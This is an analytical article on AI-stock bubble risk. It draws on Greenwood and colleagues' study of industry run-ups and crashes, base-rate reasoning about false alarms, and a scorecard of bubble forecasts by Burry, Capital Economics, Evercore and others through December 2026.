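Fama's challenge was to find a rule that picks out steep price rises in advance, and to show that declines follow. Greenwood and colleagues tested this using returns for 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. A run-up required an industry's shares to return at least 100% in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up by at least 50% over five years, to exclude rebounds from slumps. Each industry needed at least ten companies. A crash was a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

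Forty run-ups met the test, and 21 of them ended in a crash. An industry's chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period was 14%. On average, the 40 industries gained 7% in the year after a run-up and nothing over two years, which matched the market. The industries that crashed returned −42% on average over the two years, and the other 19 returned 46%.

Larger rises brought more crashes, both in the United States and in 107 run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues found in other countries.

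| Rise over two years, and margin over the market | US run-ups | US share that crashed | Share that crashed abroad | Average US return over the next two years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 36% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 42% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 50% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 53% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 67% | −10% |

Fama was therefore right about average returns after a doubling, but crash risk was still predictable. His position looks weaker after the steepest rises, although the negative averages come from only 15 to 21 cases and could be due to chance. His position also depends on comparing industries with the market. Run-ups often happen when the whole market is rising, and the market did badly afterwards too. The 40 industries returned 10% less than Treasury bills over two years.

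Chip makers as a group almost certainly qualified as a run-up during 2024, since Nvidia, the largest of them, rose about eightfold in under two years. Whether a crash followed depends on the definition. By 19 October 2026, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had fallen about 24% from its June high, according to Landoni and Wang. Investors commonly call a fall of that size a bear market, but it is little more than half the fall this study counts as a crash.

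Greenwood and colleagues then compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't, using only facts investors knew when each industry first passed the threshold.

| At the time of the run-up | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Rise over the past two years | 172% | 141% |
| Part of that rise in the second year | 123 points | 91 points |
| Change in volatility rank over a year (scale of 0 to 100) | +9 | −3 |
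| Companies that had recently listed or issued at least 5% more shares | 34% | 22% |
| CAPE of the whole market | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Book value as a fraction of market value | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |
| Trading volume rank (scale of 0 to 100) | 67 | 70 |

Accelerating prices, rising volatility and heavy share issuance were more common before crashes. Stocks of an industry's younger companies were also more likely to rise faster than those of its older ones then. Trading volume was similarly high whether or not a crash followed.

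Sales growth did not distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, either. In the American data, growing sales helped to start run-ups, but sales had been growing slightly faster in the industries that went on to crash. This matters for AI because people who think AI stocks are fairly priced often point to how fast Nvidia's and Microsoft's revenue is growing.

Some of the other signs are present today and some are not. The market's CAPE, at 38.5, is far above the average for run-ups that crashed. Issuance is rising, as SpaceX and Anthropic have listed this year and more developers plan to. But much of the boom's gain in market value has come from Nvidia and Microsoft, which listed decades ago, rather than from young companies.

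The evidence for these features is weaker than the table suggests, because Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven of them on only 40 events. At the usual standard of evidence, one in twenty useless features would pass by luck. When they raised the standard to allow for this, only acceleration still passed in the American comparison. The industries that crashed had older companies than the survivors in the United States, but younger ones abroad. The 40 events also aren't independent. Four of the 21 crashes came from industries that doubled in 1928 and 1929, and five from those that doubled in 1999 and 2000. By date, the 21 crashes fall into about eight groups.

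### False alarms

Even a good signal produces many false alarms when crashes are uncommon. Suppose 20% of booms end in a crash. A signal catches 80% of those but also flags 30% of the booms that don't crash. Out of 1,000 booms:

- 200 crash, and the signal flags 160 of them.
- 800 don't crash, and the signal flags 240 of them.

The signal gives 400 warnings, and 160 of them (40%) are right. It is useful because a warning doubles the chance of a crash from 20% to 40%, and only 7% of booms without a warning go on to crash. But somebody who acts on every warning will be wrong 60% of the time.

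The share of warnings that prove correct depends on how common crashes are as well as on the signal. The table keeps the signal the same and changes only the share of booms that crash.

| Booms that crash | Warnings that are right | Booms without a warning that crash anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 30% | 4% |
| 20% | 40% | 7% |
| 53% | 75% | 24% |

The first row uses the crash rate for any industry in any two years, and the last uses the rate after a 100% run-up. Much of the disagreement over whether a signal applies to AI stocks is therefore about which past events to compare them with. Someone who compares Nvidia with industries that have doubled starts from a crash rate of 53%, while someone who compares it with large, profitable companies in general starts from a much lower rate and would need far stronger evidence to reach the same conclusion.

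Whether selling on a warning makes sense depends on the size of the possible gains and losses as well as how often the warning is right. In the run-up study, two-year returns averaged −42% when a crash occurred and 46% otherwise. If a warning is right 40% of the time, an investor who ignores it can expect 0.4 × (−42%) + 0.6 × 46%, or about 11%. Treasury bills paying 5% a year would return about 10% over the same period, so selling would do almost as well as holding, even though the warning is wrong more often than right. If the warning is right 75% of the time, an investor who holds can expect to lose about 20%, and selling is clearly better.

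### Right but too early

In a speech on 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. Shiller had warned about high share prices the same month, when CAPE was about 28. The S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day of Greenspan's speech, more than doubled to 1,527 by March 2000, and fell to 777 at its low in October 2002.

Someone who sold $100 of shares on the day of the speech and held Treasury bills had about $129 at the bottom of the crash almost six years later, compared with about $113 for someone who kept the shares and reinvested the dividends. To keep that lead, the seller had to buy back almost exactly at the low, because by the end of 2002, less than three months later, both holdings were worth about $130.

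The warning doesn't look much better over ten years, the horizon Campbell and Shiller thought suitable for CAPE. From the end of 1996 to the end of 2006, American shares returned about 8% a year, or nearly 6% after inflation, close to their long-run average. An investor who bought at the peak in 2000 did very badly over the next ten years. Both dates fall in what most people now call the same bubble, and an investor in 1996 could not have known that the peak was more than three years away.

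Greenwood and colleagues found that in the 21 American run-ups that crashed, prices peaked about six months after the industry first passed the threshold, and rose by another 30% on average before the peak. Computer hardware passed it in March 1999. Its shares returned 103% over the next 12 months, but lost 32% over the full 24 months.

Those two numbers show why short selling is a dangerous way to bet against a bubble. A short seller who sold $100 of hardware shares in March 1999 was down $103 a year later. Brokers demand more collateral as a short position loses money, so many short sellers would have had to close theirs long before then. Anyone able to keep the position open for the second year would have made $32. A shareholder who sells too early only misses further gains.

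Put options limit the loss to what the buyer pays for them, but they expire. If a one-year option costs 10% of the share price and the crash comes in the third year, the buyer will have spent 30% on three options by then, and more if options become more expensive as volatility rises.

Professional investors face a further limit, because most of them manage other people's money. Landoni and Wang describe how the hedge-fund manager Julian Robertson correctly identified the late-1990s technology bubble and closed his fund just before it burst. Michael Burry suffered deep losses before his bet against American mortgages paid off, and more recent bets against AI shares have met the same difficulty. Wang and Chen point to theories in which sophisticated traders knowingly buy overpriced shares, expecting to sell before everyone else does. If enough of them do that, their buying makes the bubble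 larger.

Greenwood and colleagues found that an investor who wanted to avoid crashes could have done somewhat better. Over one year, it was almost impossible to gain by selling after a run-up. Over two years or more, selling when a run-up came with signs such as rising volatility or heavy issuance would have beaten holding on. This result assumes the investor already knew which signs would matter, which nobody did in 1929. Moving into Treasury bills also worked better than moving into other shares. In the 21 cases in which the industry crashed, the whole market lost an average of 13% over the same two years.

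## How bubble calls on AI stocks have fared

Since 2023, investors, banks, central bankers and academics have publicly judged whether AI stocks are in a bubble, sometimes giving a price or date. Their record shows how useful valuation and spending data have been in this boom, though it is short and the boldest forecasts are for 2027 and 2028.

Most forecasters made predictions about the S&P 500. The index stood at about 4,080 at the end of January 2023 and about 6,740 in early October 2025. According to Ehsan (2026), *This Strategist Thinks the S&P 500 Could Smash Through 8,000*, it was at 7,384 on 26 June 2026, up 7.4% for the year, which implies it ended 2025 a little below 6,900. It peaked at roughly 7,800 in early October 2026 and closed at 7,297 on 4 December, up about 6% for the year and 6% to 7% below the peak.

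### Michael Burry's bets

On 31 January 2023, Burry, who later criticized hyperscalers' depreciation, posted only the word "Sell" on Twitter, without naming an asset or a date (Daniel, 2023). ChatGPT had been out for two months, and the S&P 500 had just risen more than 6% in a month. On 30 March he wrote "I was wrong to say sell", according to ETF Stream. The index had dipped by about 5% in between, and it is now 79% higher than on the day of the first post.

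His next call was far more specific. In November 2025 he compared Nvidia with Cisco (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). The title of one of his posts, quoted by Quartz, called "supply-side gluttony" the cardinal sign of a bubble, so he was judging more by how much companies were building than by share prices. He had also bought put options on Nvidia and Palantir. Headlines valued them at $1.1 billion, but that was the value of the shares the options covered. He had paid about $10 million for each position, according to Parameter, so the most he could lose was about 2% of the headline figure.

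By September 2026 Michael Burry had sold his Nvidia puts expiring in December because they were losing value quickly as expiry approached, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Sells Nvidia Puts Days After Opening a Long Position* (2026). He also sold his December Palantir puts and said he wanted more cash, according to 东方财富网's *华尔街大空头平仓英伟达和Palantir看跌期权！* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, when the Nvidia puts would have had two weeks left.

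Burry kept his bets against Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle's shares fell on 4 December to their lowest in more than three years, so anyone who had sold them short during those three years was in profit that day, before costs. Burry's general warning in 2023 failed, and approaching expiry worked against his December options on Nvidia, but his bet against Oracle, which borrows heavily to build for OpenAI, has made money so far.

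### October 2025 and October 2026

Four groups assessed stocks at nearly the same prices in October 2025. Evercore ISI, a Wall Street research firm, forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 7,750 by the end of 2026 and gave it a 30% chance of reaching 9,000 (Axios, *S&P could hit 9,000 by end of 2026*, 2025). Two days later, Goldman Sachs said the market was not yet in a bubble, and the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers that month, 54% thought AI stocks were in a bubble.

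The S&P 500 has since gained 8%, and chip shares rose and then lost about a quarter of their value. These moves are consistent with what Goldman, the Bank and the fund managers said, because none of them said when a fall would come or how large it would be. Evercore's main forecast looked right in early October 2026, when the index was near 7,800, but it was 6% short on 4 December.

Many people who see a bubble keep their shares. Bank of America's private clients held 9.9% of their money in cash last spring, the lowest this century, and 65.3% in shares, according to 信報's *EJFQ信析丨標指未抵百年頂峰 美牛爆泡尚早* (2026). In October 2026 Michael Novogratz, founder of the investment firm Galaxy Digital, called AI the biggest bubble of our lifetimes but said investors should still take part, according to 卞's *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* (2026).

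Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, had said by early June 2026 that the AI boom showed some signs of a bubble. On 7 October he said the market was nearing the point at which bubbles start to burst. The S&P 500 was then close to its peak, so the October warning has been well timed so far. But the index falls 6% or 7% from a high in most years, so he doesn't deserve much credit yet.

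Joachim Klement, a strategist at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, changed his mind much more abruptly. In mid-September he expected the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 8,300, but by 8 October he had cut his forecast to 5,000 because hyperscalers had used up most of their free cash flow and borrowing had become expensive. He expects the bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028 but says he may be early. On 22 October, Dario Perkins of the consultancy TS Lombard forecast that the spending boom would end in early 2028, with the S&P 500 falling 30% and technology shares 40%, as 董 reports. Perkins listed six possible triggers and thought slower growth in spending would be enough, without an outright cut.

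| Date | Who | Evidence | Judgement | By 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Burry | None given | "Sell" | Retracted in two months; S&P 500 up 79% |
| 2024 | Capital Economics | Valuations against the dot-com peak | Bubble inflates through 2025 and bursts in 2026 | S&P 500 up 6% in 2026 |
| October 2025 | Evercore ISI | Profits from the AI boom | S&P 500 at 7,750 by end-2026 | Near 7,800 in October, now 6% short |
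| October 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Valuations and implied growth | Not yet a bubble | S&P 500 up 8%; the bank raised a possible earnings bubble in August 2026 |
| October 2025 | Bank of England | Stretched valuations | Greater risk of a sharp fall | S&P 500 up 8% |
| October 2025 | Fund managers | Opinion | 54% see a bubble in AI stocks | S&P 500 up 8% |
| November 2025 | Burry | Overbuilding and depreciation | Nvidia resembles Cisco | Sold his December 2026 puts in September |
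| May 2026 | Wang and Chen | Review of evidence by layer | Bubble-like pricing in some layers | Chip shares down 24% from June to 19 October |
| October 2026 | Dalio | Typical features of bubbles | Near breaking point | S&P 500 down 6% to 7% |
| October 2026 | Klement | Free cash flow and debt costs | S&P 500 at 5,000 by end-2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | TS Lombard | Outside revenue and debt | S&P 500 down 30%, from early 2028 | Not yet due |

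### Capital Economics changes its measure

Capital Economics has called the AI boom a bubble since early 2024 and has published index targets throughout. In February 2024 John Higgins said it was "impossible to know" when a bubble would burst, according to Benzinga, yet he forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2025 at 6,500, assuming its valuation would rise to about the dot-com peak. Business Insider's *AI will power the S&P 500 another 27% higher* (2024) reported that the firm's target was 7,000 by July, and Capital Economics' *Why we expect the S&P 500 to thrive in 2025* (2025) kept that target.

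The firm's July 2024 forecast was about 2% too high after eighteen months, while a simple assumption of 7.5% annual growth would have been 10% too low. The firm was more accurate in this period because it believed there was a bubble and expected it to grow.

The firm was less accurate about when the bubble would end. In 2024, two of its analysts said it would burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business' *AI-driven stock bubble to burst in 2026, report finds*. They expected AI to raise growth, inflation and then interest rates, which would lower valuations. Interest rates have risen and the forward price-to-earnings ratio has fallen, though the oil shock from the war with Iran probably explains part of the inflation. But the index has risen this year, and by February 2026 the firm had moved the date to 2027.

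Its verdict then changed with its measure.

| 2026 | Main measure | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Small-company, value and defensive shares against large, growth and cyclical ones | About 10 points ahead since January | Late stage, bursting in 2027 |
| March | Price-to-earnings ratios of technology companies | Lowest since the pandemic | Arguably burst already |
| June | CAPE of the S&P 500 | Above 40 | Possibly in the final "blow-off" phase |
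| September | CAPE, earnings growth, free cash flow, concentration and share issuance | Mostly near levels seen before past peaks | Late stage, bursting from 2027 |
| November | Revenue needed to justify the spending | Ten times today's by 2030 | Spending falls in 2028, and shares fall before that |

The February reading relied on one precedent. *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Higgins's comparison with April 1999, when small companies began to outperform about 11 months before the dot-com crash. Higgins thought the 2026 shift was still too small to mean much.

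In March he divided the share prices of technology companies by their current earnings. According to Rogelberg, that ratio had peaked at nearly 75 in late 2024, compared with more than 150 in the early 2000s, and had since dropped sharply. In June he used CAPE, which the recent jump in profits had barely affected. The March ratio is a better guide than CAPE only if the new profits last.

Higgins doubted that they would last, as he had in March. His other reasons for preferring CAPE, given in *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says*, were high technology spending relative to GDP and a near-record ratio of companies' market value to their net worth. His underlying view changed less than the headlines, which reported in February that the bubble would burst the following year, in March that it had burst, and in September, again, that it would burst the following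 year.

Another measure was less alarming in June. 信報's analysts fitted a long-run trend line to the S&P 500 and found the index more than one standard deviation above it, compared with two in 2000. They calculated that the index could rise another 16%, to 8,800, before matching that extreme. Using a single peak as the upper limit assumes that this boom can go as far as the last one.

In September James Reilly of Capital Economics combined several signs of a bubble (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*). Two of them, a high CAPE and high share prices relative to Treasury bonds, overlap because both measures rise with share prices, so they shouldn't count as separate warnings. Reilly forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,250 by the end of 2026 and fall 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027. His colleagues' "best guess" was that the bubble would begin to burst in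 2027, with a fall of at least 20% (CBS News, *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*).

The firm's Vicky Redwood later forecast that the index would end 2027 at 12% below its early-November level (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). That is about 6,500, the same target as before. Because the index fell early and from a lower peak than the firm had expected, the target is now only 17% below the high. A year-end level of 6,500 would therefore no longer count as a burst under the September definition.

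### What has fallen

Chip shares fell first. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index's 24% drop began in June, but the S&P 500 didn't peak until early October.

Chinese AI shares fell much further. Shanghai's STAR50 index of AI and semiconductor companies lost 40%, or about $480 billion, in less than four months, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The article attributes the fall to worries about AI demand and curbs on Chinese exports. By late November, Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech index was down 38% for the year, its worst on record, according to Faisal's *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) said the falls did not necessarily mean trouble for the global market.

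AI stocks sold off on 4 December after the reports about Nvidia's accounts and OpenAI's revenue. An hour before the close, CoreWeave was down 12% and Broadcom 8.1%, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one session. The S&P 500 lost about 1.5%, although more of its stocks rose than fell. If technology still makes up 37% of the market, the sector's 3.8% drop accounts for nearly all of that loss. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also reported weak jobs data, but they eased fears of higher interest rates.

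### What the falls show under each definition

If a bubble is the part of a price above fundamental value, these falls show only that investors now think the shares are worth less. The chip shares fell while the wider index rose, so a general rise in required returns can't be the main cause. Investors must have changed their view of chip makers' profits or risks. The $30 share in the earlier example needs growth of 10.3% a year for a decade to be fairly priced. If investors expected only 6.7%, its price would fall 24%. Disappointing news could lower their expectations that much even if there had been no bubble.

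The Chinese case is more suggestive of a bubble. Analysts had cut their earnings forecasts for Hang Seng Tech companies by only 2.5% from October's highs, so most of the 38% fall came from investors paying less relative to expected profits. Investors may have stopped overpaying, but they may also have become more worried about export controls and competition over the longer term, which forecasts for the next year hardly reflect.

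Stiglitz's definition of a bubble depends on whether holders were counting on resale. SoftBank's swing shows how quickly they changed their minds about one company, but not why they had held the shares.

Under Fama's definition, a rise in prices is a bubble only if somebody could have predicted the fall. The STAR50's drop is as large as the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, but the American chip index has fallen by less, and the two-year window for a crash after the chip makers' 2024 run-up is ending or has ended. Capital Economics expected American shares to fall only after rising to 8,250, and its June verdict of a "blow-off" implied further gains. The falls so far are therefore weak evidence that its method can predict them.

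For the statistical tests, a fall of 24% simply ends an episode of accelerating prices, whatever started it.

### Wang and Chen's verdict by layer

In May 2026, Wang and Chen judged different parts of the industry separately. They saw bubble-like pricing in private model developers, application companies with thin profits, speculative data-centre projects, and assets whose value depends on distant productivity gains. They thought the largest listed infrastructure companies had substantial support from revenue and high margins. Their scale runs from "buildout", where cash flow plausibly supports heavy investment, through "boom" and "bubble risk" to "fragile bubble", where companies also depend on outside finance and lose more on each sale. Their review is qualitative and adds no new estimates.

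Prices have since moved against the ranking. Chip makers, the layer whose prices were best supported by evidence, lost about a quarter of their value. Anthropic, a model developer, began trading above its offer price after what *Is Anthropic's IPO the Peak of the AI Boom?* (Ansari, 2026) calls the biggest IPO in history. This doesn't refute Wang and Chen, who had warned that chip demand depended on a few customers and perhaps on duplicate orders. They were also comparing prices with evidence, not predicting which shares would fall first.

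Some of their ideas are testable. They expect leading infrastructure companies to show weaker signs of a bubble after adjusting for revenue growth, and Nvidia fits, since its explosive signal disappeared when Chen and colleagues made that adjustment. They also expect stronger signs among application companies. Sarkar and Wells found signs of explosive prices for Palantir, but also for several chip makers, and their test does not adjust for revenue.

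### What a forecast must state

A forecast can be scored only if it names the asset, the size of the move, the starting price and the deadline. Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, came close in September when he warned that the AI bubble could pop if the ten-year Treasury yield "decisively breaches" 5%. The yield was 5.08% on 3 December and 5.02% the next day, but it is unclear whether that counts as a decisive breach.

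Klement's advice to clients is easier to check. He told them to hold their stocks until the S&P 500 falls below its average over the past 200 days, then switch to food, tobacco and drug companies. Anyone can test that rule on past data and count the false alarms.

A forecaster should also give a probability, because "best guess" could mean 25% or 60%, and the difference matters to an investor deciding whether to sell. One common method scores a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the S&P 500 ends 2026 below 9,000, Evercore's 30% scores 0.09, and a 60% forecast would score 0.36. One result can't show that 30% was right, since an event with that chance usually doesn't happen. Separating skill from luck takes dozens of such forecasts.

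In September, Ed Yardeni raised his odds of a bearish outcome this decade from 20% to 30%. The change improves his Brier score, on which lower is better, from 0.64 to 0.49 if the bearish outcome happens and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.09 if it doesn't.

Bubble calls also have to do better than repeated guessing. Since 1950, the S&P 500 has begun a fall of 20% or more in about one year out of seven, so someone with no skill who predicted such a fall every year would have a 54% chance of being right at least once in five years. Capital Economics moved its date from 2026 to 2027, which counts as another attempt, and its record should include the miss.

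Several forecasts are specific enough to check. The last column gives the change needed from the close on 4 December.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | S&P 500 at 7,750 | End of 2026 | +6% |
| Capital Economics | S&P 500 at 8,250 | End of 2026 | +13% |
| Capital Economics | S&P 500 at 6,500 | End of 2027 | −11% |
| Klement | S&P 500 at 5,000 | End of 2027 | −31% |
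| Capital Economics | US shares return 4.3% a year | End of 2033 | About +10% in total, with dividends |

The forecast in the last row dates from 2024, and the estimate measures returns from July of that year. Shares have done so well since then that they could return little more than 1% a year until 2033 and still match the forecast. Capital Economics could therefore be right about returns over the decade even if it was wrong about when the bubble would burst.
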